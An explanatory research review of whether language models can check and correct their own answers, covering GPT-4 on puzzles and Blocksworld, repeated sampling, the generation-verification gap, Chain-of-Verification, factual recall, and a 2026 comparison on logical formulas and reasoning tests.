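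Step-by-step checking didn't solve the problem on the other tasks, where the loop scored 0% on colouring, 53% on Blocksworld and 5% on disguised Blocksworld. GPT-4 still rejected 60% of right colourings and 73% of right disguised plans. The colouring score is lower than the 60% rejection rate would suggest, since accepting 40% of the 16 right first answers should have kept about six. Perhaps GPT-4 judged its own colourings less accurately than the constructed ones, as it did with expressions.

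Stechly and colleagues note that all these checks are fairly simple and linear, so working step by step should help with all of them. But checking a colouring takes many more comparisons than checking an expression takes operations.

### What feedback adds to a sound verifier

When a sound verifier checks the answers, any remaining failures occur because GPT-4 did not find a correct one. The experiment then shows whether GPT-4 uses accurate criticism. For comparison, the researchers also removed the feedback and history, and sent GPT-4 the original prompt repeatedly until the verifier accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

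| Task | Told only "wrong" | Told the first error | Told every error | 15 fresh answers | 25 fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 36% | 38% | not tested | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

On three of the tasks, detailed feedback made almost no difference, and sampling 15 fresh answers gave most or all of the same gain. Fresh answers also take less compute, because the prompt stays short. In the correction loop, every prompt includes all the earlier attempts, so the total text grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds.

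In one printed run, accurate feedback did little to help GPT-4. The puzzle was to make 24 from 1, 1, 4 and 6, which can be solved with 4 × 6 × 1 × 1. GPT-4 needed seven corrections. One of its answers, 6 ÷ (1 ÷ 4), equals 24 but leaves out a 1. After the verifier pointed this out, GPT-4 used all four numbers but got 15, then 18, then 17.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the level of feedback hardly matters, but this overlooks their own Blocksworld results, where naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, while 25 fresh answers reached only 72%. An error message may be more useful in Blocksworld because it identifies a step to change and the condition that the step violates, whereas "this makes 15" doesn't show which part of the expression to change.

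Later evidence on plan repair is less encouraging. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) tested models on Blocksworld problems that require a new plan partway through, with VAL checking the plans. Feedback that located the error sometimes helped models fix a nearly correct plan, but not reliably.

### How much repeated sampling should help

If each attempt at a puzzle succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 5%, this gives 54% for 15 attempts and 72% for 25. On the Game of 24, GPT-4 actually scored 28% and 42%.

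Such a shortfall comes mostly from averaging over puzzles of unequal difficulty, as it did with the 100 chains of thought in the tree-search experiment. Suppose GPT-4 solves half the puzzles one time in ten and never solves the others. Its average is still 5%, but 15 attempts will solve only 40% of the puzzles, and more attempts can never raise that above 50%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) work out the general case in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* The chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts on any one problem, but its average over many problems can shrink much more slowly, because a few very hard problems make up more and more of the failures.

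For the Game of 24, though, part of the shortfall could be luck, because the 5% is based on only five right answers out of 100. A true rate of 2.2% would predict both 28% and 42% even if every puzzle were equally hard. But it would also predict 96% for 150 attempts, and GPT-4 reached only 70%, so luck doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

The results on the other tasks are clearer. The formula predicts 93% for 15 attempts at colouring and over 99% for Blocksworld, but the actual scores were 40% and 68%. Iyengar gives a similar case from competition mathematics. A small Llama model solved the average problem 27% of the time, so the formula predicts that ten attempts would solve 96% of the problems. The model's measured success rates on individual problems imply 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128.

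### Models that propose and programs that verify

Stechly and colleagues conclude that a language model should mainly generate ideas, and that an external program should accept or reject them. They connect this to LLM-Modulo, an earlier proposal by Kambhampati and others for combining models with external checkers. Where no sound verifier exists, they expect a set of partial critics to take its place. Each critic would test a plan by its own criteria, and the plan would count as verified if the critics agreed on it.

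The experiment supports this advice well for tasks with a quick and complete check. A few lines of arithmetic can show whether an expression makes 24, so there is no good reason to ask GPT-4 if you can run them. The advice is harder to follow for tasks without such a check. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) contrasts proof checkers, which never accept a wrong proof, with imperfect checkers such as unit tests, which wrong code can pass. Generating more attempts doesn't help distinguish that code from a correct answer.

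According to Iyengar's formula, as the number of attempts grows, the success rate levels off at the share of accepted answers that are right. Asking more models to judge the answers may not raise this limit much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight model judges.

Models increasingly write the verifiers too. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write checking programs for 222 tasks of the kind that AI agents do, such as changing a booking or repairing code. They then ran the programs on solutions known to be valid or invalid. The best model in the main comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs that accepted 67.4% of the valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of the invalid ones. For all 19 models, false negatives (valid solutions rejected) were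 more common than false positives.

In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed in detail, about nine in ten false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. One of GPT-6 Astra's programs, for a banking task, left a harmless query off its list of permitted operations. All nine valid test solutions used that query, so the program rejected them. A single trial run with a correct solution would have exposed the fault, but the model had used up its allowed trial runs.

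People write faulty verifiers as well. Yin and colleagues discarded 45 of their original 267 tasks because of defects in the existing benchmarks, and in 35 of those the verifier counted skipped tests as passes. A check for the Game of 24 is much simpler than any of these verifiers, so the results are weak evidence about puzzles, but they show that moving the check into a program only helps if the program is correct.

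A partial check may still be useful. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a program that tests the equations in a model's reasoning as the model writes, and prompts a correction when one fails. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds and needs no second model. The program tests only equations the model writes out, so a solution based on a misreading of the question can pass every check.

### Newer models as checkers

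Newer models have done much better than GPT-4 did in 2023 on the same kinds of task, so GPT-4's failures don't settle whether a model can check its own answers. The most direct counterevidence comes from *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, wrote Blocksworld plans, checked them and tried again for up to ten rounds. The table compares these results with GPT-4's, but the comparison is only approximate because Bohnet and colleagues used a formal planning language and gave Gemini 16 worked examples.

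| Task and model | Single answer | Self-checked loop | Loop with a sound verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, GPT-4 | 40% | 55% | 60–87% |
| Blocksworld, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Disguised Blocksworld, GPT-4 | 4% | 0% | 6–10% |
| Disguised Blocksworld, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |

When Gemini checked each plan five times and took a majority vote, it reached 89.3% on Blocksworld, within about two points of its score with the sound verifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% with a single check per round, and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. A smaller open model, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, did not improve on Blocksworld.

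Most of the improvement came from the wording of the checking prompt. It told Gemini to take each action in turn, look up its conditions, confirm that they held, and write out the resulting state. On a larger set of problems with up to seven blocks, the full prompt raised accuracy from about 56% to 79.5%. Without the task definition and these three steps, accuracy reached only 64.0%. With just a general request to reason through the plan, it reached 57.5%, a gain so small that a test of this prompt alone would have suggested that Gemini can't correct its own plans.

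Part of the gain may come from step-by-step reasoning that the first attempt lacked. Bohnet and colleagues mention chain-of-thought planning only as a possible extension, so the model apparently had to track every state when checking a plan but not when writing one. The initial response was therefore not the best possible. Even so, the near match with a sound verifier is strong evidence that Gemini could carry out this check. It rarely rejected a correct plan, and most of its remaining errors were accepting wrong ones.

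Newer models have also improved at graph colouring, where GPT-4 failed worst. In FINEREASON, the puzzle benchmark that supplied the test of partial Game of 24 solutions, Chen and colleagues asked models whether partly coloured graphs could still be completed, which is harder than checking a finished colouring. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, was right 56.4% of the time, little better than guessing. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, were right 94.6% and 92.6% of the time. On partly filled Sudoku grids, o1 scored 81.0%.

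Judging a position well doesn't guarantee a good next move. Chen and colleagues also told the models whether each position was solvable and asked for the next step, which at a dead end means undoing the last one. On colouring, o1 got only 65.0% of these right. On Sudoku, most models were much better at continuing from a solvable position than at undoing a step at a dead end, though self-correction requires both.

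Better reasoning also doesn't always make a separate self-check worthwhile. Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, and the strongest reasoning models gained least from checking their own answers. One likely reason is that these models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1% to 2% of those by older Llama and Qwen models. Another likely reason is that models were more inclined to accept wrong answers that resembled their own. The same reasoning models were better at checking answers from other model families, so a user without a sound verifier may do better to have a model from a different family check the answer.

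The typical error has also changed. GPT-4 mostly rejected right colourings, but many later checkers accept too many wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on checkers used in training, cites a model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to competition mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. It also cites a specialised scoring model that erred the other way, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of right ones, so users can't assume which way a new checker will err.

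Even a checker that is about as likely to reject a right answer as to accept a wrong one can become too strict during a long loop. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* reports this for eight open models on mathematics, science and commonsense questions. Over all rounds, the models caught about 76% of wrong answers and accepted about 75% of right ones, but the share of right answers accepted fell sharply from round to round. Selection probably explains some of the fall, because right answers that are easy to recognise leave the loop early and those that remain have already been rejected at least once. The loop still did more good than harm, correcting 10.8% of the answers that were wrong at first and spoiling 3.9% of those that were right.

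## Sudoku, trivia and lists of facts

A revision loop depends on a model's ability both to judge an answer and to rewrite it. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that built ProgCo, tested judging alone by having models filter their own answers. Filtering helped a few large models a great deal on Sudoku, where a model can check an answer using only the puzzle. On trivia, where the model has to know the fact to check the answer, the gain was less than one percentage point for every model.

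### The generation-verification gap

The generation-verification gap is the gain in expected score when a model's answers are filtered or reweighted by a verifier's judgements. For a model f that writes the answers and a model g that judges them, Song and colleagues define it as

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û)]) − J(f)

J is the average score over all questions, û is the verdict or rating that g gives an answer, and w turns û into a weight. In the simplest case, w is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, so the first term is the average score of the accepted answers. The gap then closely resembles the verifier gain that Lu and colleagues use. When a model judges its own answers, f and g are the same.

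Suppose a model answers one question ten times and gets it right four times. It then judges each answer and accepts five, of which three are right. Accuracy is 40% before filtering and 60% after, so the gap is 20 percentage points. A model that accepted all ten answers, or picked five at random, would have an expected gap of zero.

The gap doesn't reflect how many right answers the model rejects, as long as it accepts some. If the model accepted only one of the ten answers and that one was right, the gap would be 60 points, even though the model had rejected three other right answers. In a revision loop, the model could then replace those three with wrong ones.

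A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, and its few errors are probably subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement and then averages over questions:

relative gap = average over questions of (A′ − A) ÷ (1 − A)

A is the share of answers to a question that are right before filtering, and A′ is the share after. In the example this is 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or 33%.

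The relative gap can't exceed 100%, but it can fall far below −100%. If nine of ten answers to another question are right and the model accepts only one right answer and one wrong one, accuracy drops from 90% to 50% and the relative gap is −400%. One question like this can outweigh many where filtering helped, so a strongly negative relative gap doesn't necessarily mean filtering did much harm overall.

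Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question and one verdict on each answer. They mostly used base models (those without chat training) with up to 72 billion parameters. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, filtering did not help the smallest models and usually added a few points for larger ones. When Qwen-1.5 models reasoned before giving a yes-or-no verdict, the relative gap rose from about zero at 0.5 billion parameters to 22% at 72 billion. When one model judged another's answers, the gap was larger with stronger judges and smaller with stronger writers, whose errors were harder to spot.

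### Four-by-four Sudoku

A small Sudoku has 16 cells, and each row, column and two-by-two box must contain the digits 1 to 4. Checking a finished grid means looking at twelve groups of four digits and comparing the grid with the printed clues. Song and colleagues used 288 such puzzles, each with a single solution, and had the models reason step by step when solving and when checking.

The table gives the average share of right answers for the largest models in each family, with one smaller model for comparison.

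| Model | Before filtering | After filtering | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 72B | 8.8% | 25.8% | +193% |
| Qwen-2 72B, chat version | 8.2% | 31.1% | +282% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.7% | 7.2% | +327% |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 2.0% | 3.3% | +61% |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 4.5% | 2.7% | −39% |
| Llama-3 70B | 1.6% | 0.8% | −52% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.9% | 0.0% | −100% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 2.1% | 2.0% | −3% |

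Song and colleagues put the improvement at 50% to 300% for the models that improved, which is much larger than on mathematics. Most smaller models gained nothing worth mentioning. (Yi-1.5 with 6 billion parameters doubled its accuracy, but only from 0.6% to 1.2%, and its relative gap was negative.)

These percentages make the checking look better than it was, because the models started from very low scores. Even after the chat version of Qwen-2 72B filtered its answers, more than two-thirds of those it kept were wrong. So the models that improved could tell right grids from wrong ones better than chance, but were far from checking them reliably.

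Song and colleagues suggest that checking a Sudoku, though easier than solving one, still takes some reasoning and planning that smaller models lack. They add that most models were probably trained on examples of people checking mathematics but not Sudoku, which would explain why many models that could filter their GSM8K answers could not do the same for Sudoku. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

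Size can't be the whole explanation. Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B are the same size and solved almost the same share of puzzles, yet filtering halved one model's accuracy and quadrupled the other's. Some difference in their training must have caused this while having little effect on how well they solved the puzzles. This fits the second half of the hypothesis better than the first, although nobody outside the developers knows how much Sudoku checking was in either model's training data.

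Song and colleagues print a sample check with their prompts, and it shows how the easy steps can go wrong. The puzzle has a 3 in two cells where the proposed grid has a 4. The check lists both cells of the grid as 3 and passes them. It still correctly rejects the grid, because one row also repeats a digit, but it would have accepted a grid whose only fault was a changed clue.

All these models are old. Newer reasoning models can probably check a finished four-by-four grid with few errors, since o1 already did fairly well at the harder task of judging partly filled grids.

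### Trivia questions

For trivia, Song and colleagues had 21 models answer 3,610 questions from memory. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Accuracy ranged from about 6% to 46%, which left plenty of room for improvement, but the largest gain was 0.8 points, and several models lost a point or two.

The models had to judge trivia answers without reasoning, which weakens this comparison. The researchers took the probability that a model assigned to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect", and kept the 20% of answers with the highest probabilities. Such verdicts can be unreliable. On GSM8K, they lowered the accuracy of Qwen-1.5 14B by 5.6 points, while verdicts given after reasoning raised it by 1.8 points.

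But the quick verdict worked for most models on mathematics. With it, Llama-3.1 70B gained 6.8 points on GSM8K and 0.4 on trivia, and Yi-1.5 9B gained 7.5 and 0.2, so the method alone doesn't explain the missing gain on trivia. Lu and colleagues also had their models reason before every verdict, and found larger gains on Sudoku, satisfiability and mathematics than on questions that require knowledge of science, social science or everyday life.

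Song and colleagues had expected this result. They reason that answering a trivia question depends only on having learned the fact in training, so a check adds little. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, nothing in the question contradicts that answer. To reject it, the model has to remember that the capital is Canberra, and if it remembered that readily, it would probably have answered Canberra to begin with. By contrast, when a Sudoku grid has two 1s in the same row, the contradiction is in the text itself.

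Mathematics word problems lie in between, because a model can work through the numbers in the question again, perhaps by a different method. It can't do this for an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) similarly argues that generating valid statements is in some sense harder than judging whether they are valid, because generating them implicitly requires judging every candidate. But when facts follow no pattern, a model has no basis for judging them either. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

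Checking may still help, though, because a model may store a fact but fail to recall it when asked a particular question. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But without reasoning first, these models failed on roughly a quarter to a third of the facts when the questions were worded differently and asked in both directions.

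The models had more trouble recalling a fact when the question reversed the order in which a passage had stated it. For example, if a passage mentions that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club, asking where Oasis first played follows the original order, while asking which band played its first show at the Boardwalk reverses it. GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts on questions in the original order and 74% on reversed ones. Reversed questions were no harder when the models only had to pick the right answer from four options, so they could recognise answers that they had failed to produce.

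That kind of recognition is easier than self-correction, because one of the four options is always right, while a model reviewing its own answer may have only a wrong one to consider. Sampling many answers doesn't always produce a right one. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases in which a model's internal workings show that it knows the answer perfectly, but it is very unlikely to write that answer even once in repeated attempts.

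Calderon and colleagues report that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of those they hadn't stored. Reviewing an answer could therefore correct a factual error if the model reasons during the review and didn't the first time. But a fair test of revision would let the model reason before its first answer too.

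### Lists that split into single questions

Some factual answers consist of many separate claims, which a model can check one at a time. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes asking ChatGPT for politicians born in New York City. Its list included Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. When asked separately where each person was born, ChatGPT answered Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg. It then revised the list, keeping Trump and dropping the other two.

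The method has four steps:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It writes questions that test the claims in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It revises the draft in the light of the answers.

Dhuliawala and colleagues varied how the third step works. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers together in a prompt that includes the draft. In the two-step version, it answers all the questions in a new prompt that leaves out the draft. In the factored version, it answers each question in a separate prompt, so it can't copy from the draft or its other answers.

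The main test had 56 requests to list people of a given profession born in a given city, with the correct answers taken from Wikidata, a public database. The model was Llama 65B, which had no chat training and learned the format from worked examples.

| Version | Share of listed names that were right | Right names per list | Wrong names per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 0.59 | 2.95 |
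| Joint | 29% | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Two-step | 36% | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Factored | 32% | 0.38 | 0.79 |

The share of right names doubled only because the lists became much shorter. The two-step version removed 77% of the wrong names but also 36% of the right ones, or about 12 of 33 over all 56 lists. Dhuliawala and colleagues call this loss relatively small, which seems to understate it. The factored version did better on a harder test, with requests such as Mexican animated horror films. It raised the share of right names from 12% to 22%, while right names per list fell only from 0.55 to 0.52.

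Splitting the list into questions about each person helps because it reverses the order of recall. To list politicians born in New York, the model has to go from a place to people, but biographies usually go from a person to a birthplace. Asking where Clinton was born follows the usual order, and the reversed questions in Calderon and colleagues' test suggest that this makes recall easier. The model answered about 70% of the single questions correctly, and Dhuliawala and colleagues contrast this with the 17% of listed names that were right. The two figures measure different things, since a model can know the birthplace of someone who doesn't belong on the list.

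The form of the question may matter too, since a yes-or-no question, unlike an open one, gives the model a claim to agree with. On the harder lists, the factored version reached 22% with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions, a small difference on 55 lists. But ChatGPT showed a similar tendency in a few examples, agreeing with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true.

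If 70% of the individual answers are right, 30% are wrong. A wrong birthplace for someone born in New York will usually remove that person from the list, which would explain why the method lost about a third of the right names. Someone born elsewhere wrongly stays on the list only if the model happens to answer New York. The model will also rarely check a long list without a mistake. With ten names and independent errors, the chance that all ten answers are right is about 3%.

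These questions also can't show which names are missing, because each one starts from a name already in the draft. Wikidata had about 600 right names for a typical request, and the model's drafts contained fewer than one of them on average. Asking who else belongs on the list would repeat the original request. In the required-words task, by contrast, the prompt contains the full list of words, so an omission is as easy to find as a mistake.

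Checking can add right answers when a question asks for a specific fact. Dhuliawala and colleagues also tried 418 questions with several short answers each, such as who invented the printing press and in what year. If the draft has the wrong year, asking for the year may produce the right one to replace it. By contrast, learning that Clinton was born in Chicago doesn't supply another name for a list of people born in New York. On the 418 questions, the share of right answers that the model found rose from 38% to 46%.

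The largest gain came on short biographies. An automatic checker with access to Wikipedia found support for 55.9% of the statements in the drafts. The factored version raised this to 63.7%, and an extra prompt that compared each answer with the draft raised it to 71.4%. The biographies shrank from an average of 16.6 statements to 12.3, which works out to a loss of roughly half a true statement and nearly four false ones per biography. Shortening alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because cutting another model's biographies to ten sentences raised its score by only 1.4 points.

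A system with a search engine still did better on very rare facts. Dhuliawala and colleagues recommend combining their method with search, since a model's own checks are limited by what it knows. They didn't compare their method with sampling several drafts and keeping the claims that recur, so it's unclear whether the questions help more than simple repetition.

### Facts that newer models can judge but not state

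In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) dispute the conclusion that factual tasks have no generation-verification gap. They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 150 invented facts, for example that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. All the models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was correct before they could state the answer. With enough training, the two abilities usually converged. Further training on unrelated facts damaged the ability to state the answers more than the ability to judge them.

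Davidson and colleagues propose that Song and colleagues found no gap because their trivia questions concerned well-covered facts, on which the two abilities had already converged. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the largest Qwen-2 model's score of only 41% on those questions, which shows that it was far from having learned all the answers.

More likely, the two teams measured different things. Song and colleagues' models judged their own answers, including the wrong answers they found most plausible. Davidson and colleagues supplied the answers, one right and one wrong for each fact. They also compared the rate of correct judgements directly with the rate of correct statements, although guessing gets 50% of the judgements right and almost none of the statements.

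That difference matters in their tests of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, then OpenAI's and Google's leading models. The models had to state or judge past stock-index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. The last column of the table shows what a model would score if it could judge only the facts it could also state and guessed on the rest.

| Model | Facts stated correctly | Supplied answers judged correctly | Expected from stating plus guessing |
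|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |

The last two columns are almost the same. Davidson and colleagues report gaps of 18 to 33 points for these five models, but guessing can account for nearly all of the gap on average. They define a correction for guessing but don't apply it to these figures.

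Judging was easier than answering in some cases, though the averages don't show it. GPT 5.4 correctly stated the scores of half the basketball games from around 2013. When asked to judge scores, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the altered ones, an average of 84%. It would have averaged 75% if it had judged correctly only the scores it could state and guessed on the rest. If it judged its own answers equally well, about 87% of those it accepted would be right, up from 50% without filtering. But the altered scores were random changes of up to ten points, and a model's own errors are probably harder for it to reject, as they were for GPT-4 on the Game of 24. Davidson and colleagues didn't test whether models could use their judgements to improve their own answers.

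Raising reasoning effort from low to medium barely changed the rate of correct statements and made GPT 5.4 accept both right and wrong answers more often. Calderon and colleagues got a more encouraging result, but they compared reasoning with no reasoning and tested encyclopaedia facts, which related memories might help a model recall. Such memories seem unlikely to help with a lottery number.

Models have particular trouble catching outdated facts when they check their own answers. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version and trained the models further, the models stated the new answer but still accepted the old one. Similarly, when asked about positions on the weekly American music chart, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 rejected a random top-ten song more often than a song that had held the position a week earlier or later. Models are also likely to make this kind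 of mistake, giving an answer that used to be true or was nearly true.

A second model from another company may not catch these mistakes. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same altered basketball score in 17% of cases, more than twice as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

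## Logical formulas and reasoning tests: a 2026 comparison

If self-correction works because answers are easy to check, revision should help most on tasks where checking is easiest. Stav and colleagues tested this prediction in June 2026 with five recent models, which revised their answers without outside help. On logical formulas, revision removed 46% to 100% of each model's errors and made almost no right answers wrong. Across a wider set of reasoning tasks, ease of checking predicted the gain moderately well, but some of that gain probably came from prompts that invited step-by-step reasoning only at the revision stage.

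### Checking and repairing a formula

In Boolean satisfiability, a clause holds if at least one of its parts is true, and every clause must hold. Take the formula

(a or b), (not a or c), (not b or not c)

and suppose a model sets all three variables to true. The first clause holds because a is true, and the second because c is true. The third fails, because "not b" and "not c" are both false.

A failed clause also helps with the repair, because any solution must change at least one of its variables, in this case b or c. Changing either to false fixes the third clause, but changing c breaks the second. Changing b leaves the other two true, so the repaired answer is a true, b false, c true.

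*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that does the full check by confirming that every variable has a value, then that every clause holds.

### The test on 234 formulas

Stav and colleagues gave each model 234 formulas. The example they print has 19 variables and 40 clauses with two to four parts each. There are 524,288 ways to set 19 variables, so a computer can try them all almost instantly. A random formula with this mix of clauses would have several hundred solutions on average.

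Every formula had a solution, and the models were told this in the first prompt. They therefore never had to recognise an impossible formula, something Zhang and colleagues found most models do badly. Zhang and colleagues also explain that random formulas with three-part clauses are hardest for ordinary solving programs at about 4.26 clauses per variable. The printed formula has 2.1 clauses per variable, though the comparison is rough because its clauses vary in length.

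After the model answered, it received a second prompt that presented its answer as a "proposed solution", with instructions to check each clause in turn and then confirm or correct the answer. The model had one round of revision. In the table, "errors removed" is the net fall in wrong answers as a share of the wrong first answers.

| Model | First answer | After revision | Errors removed | Right answers spoiled |
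|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 46% | 5 of 81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0 of 177 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 66% | 1 of 184 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 57% | 1 of 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0 of 227 |

The average of the five error reductions is 68.5%. Stav and colleagues give 65.66%, which doesn't follow from their accuracies. Without Gemini 3 Pro the average is 60.66%, so the published figure may be a misprint of that. Gemini 3 Pro's 100% reduction is based on only seven errors. Across all answers, errors fell from 359 to 154, or by 57%.

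The five models kept 804 of their 811 right answers and corrected 212 of their 359 wrong ones. Mistral Large spoiled right answers most often, changing 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong. If a typical formula has 40 clauses, a model that keeps 99% of its right answers purely by checking them can misjudge only about one clause in 4,000. GPT-4 was much less reliable in 2023, when it rejected almost every correct graph colouring.

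Stav and colleagues report whether the answers were right before and after revision, but not how often the model was right about its first answer, so their figures don't measure the checking directly. A model could wrongly reject a correct assignment and then find another one, or it could ignore its first answer and solve the formula again. Comparing each of the model's verdicts with a program's would show how often it checks correctly.

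### Other tests and word games

The same models also answered questions from *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks by Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) that range from counting objects in long lists to recognising sarcasm. Stav and colleagues used about 500 short-answer and 400 multiple-choice questions from it, and 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge. Each model answered a question, critiqued its answer, then answered again. The table shows accuracy before and after the critique.

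| Model | Extra Hard, short answer | Extra Hard, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

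(The last row is Gemini 3 Pro on the first two tests and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, because Google withdrew the newer model's preview version partway through.)

Revision changed as many as 13.25% of answers from right to wrong on the reasoning tests, compared with at most 2.1% on formulas. These figures understate the difference because they are shares of all the questions, and the models had fewer right answers to lose on the harder tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 17 of its 22 right answers to wrong ones, which was 8.5% of all its answers.

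Claude's score on that test still rose, from 22 correct answers to 27. After revision, it correctly answered 5 of the 22 questions it had first got right and 22 of the 178 it had first got wrong. Those rates, 23% and 12%, are what one might expect if the model had mostly answered the questions afresh. When almost all the first answers are wrong, a model can lose most of its correct ones and still raise its score, so a small gain here is weak evidence that it can recognise its errors.

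Stav and colleagues also tried three word games, where they expected revision to work more like a second opinion than a check. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite tripled its score at Wordle, in which a player guesses a hidden word from feedback on earlier guesses. A player can check that a guess fits the earlier feedback, but not that it is a good one. In Codenames, the model must give one clue that points to three of six words. Gemini 3 Pro's clues improved when it revised them, but Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 98.7% of its clues and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Revision can therefore help even when answers are hard to check, but little then stops a model from replacing good answers.

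### Does ease of checking predict the gain?

The 23 tasks in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* allowed a more direct test of the prediction. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated each task from 1 to 100 on how easy its answers are to check and how much reasoning it requires. They received descriptions of all the tasks, plus five sample questions with answers from the task they were rating. Stav and colleagues averaged the two ratings and compared the result with the five models' average gain from revision.

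The gain had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the ratings for ease of checking and 0.54 with the ratings for reasoning, both statistically significant. Its correlation with the accuracy of the first answers was only 0.05, so the ratings weren't just measuring how hard the tasks were.

Some individual tasks fit the prediction badly.

| Task | Ease of checking | Reasoning required | Average gain in points |
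|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles | 36 | 97 | +16.2 |
| Time arithmetic | 66 | 60 | +12.7 |
| Object counting | 70 | 34 | +10.1 |
| Word sorting | 74 | 46 | +7.9 |
| Dyck languages | 83 | 66 | +3.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 32 | 90 | −2.1 |
| Sarcasm | 18 | 22 | −3.4 |
| Movie recommendation | 8 | 12 | −4.3 |

Self-correction helped most on zebra puzzles, although the judges rated them fairly hard to check. These puzzles give clues about several people and their belongings, and a solver normally fills in a whole grid, which can be checked against the clues. But Kazemi and colleagues ask only for one person's position, so the answer is a single number, and checking it means solving the puzzle again.

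Dyck languages, the task rated easiest to check, gained little from self-correction. The name refers to sequences of matching brackets, but the task is to find the first mistake in another model's reasoning about such a sequence. Checking an answer means confirming that the named step is wrong and that every earlier step is right. The task therefore requires much the same skill as self-correction, and a model that misses the mistake the first time may well miss it again.

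The correlation also depends heavily on the tasks at the bottom of the scale. Six tasks, including sarcasm, sports knowledge, movie recommendation and choosing the funniest cartoon caption, scored below 30 for ease of checking. They lost about one point on average, while the other 17 gained about six. Among those 17, the correlation calculated from the published figures is only about 0.2. Some drop is normal when the range of ratings narrows, but the ratings do little to predict which of the remaining tasks will gain most.

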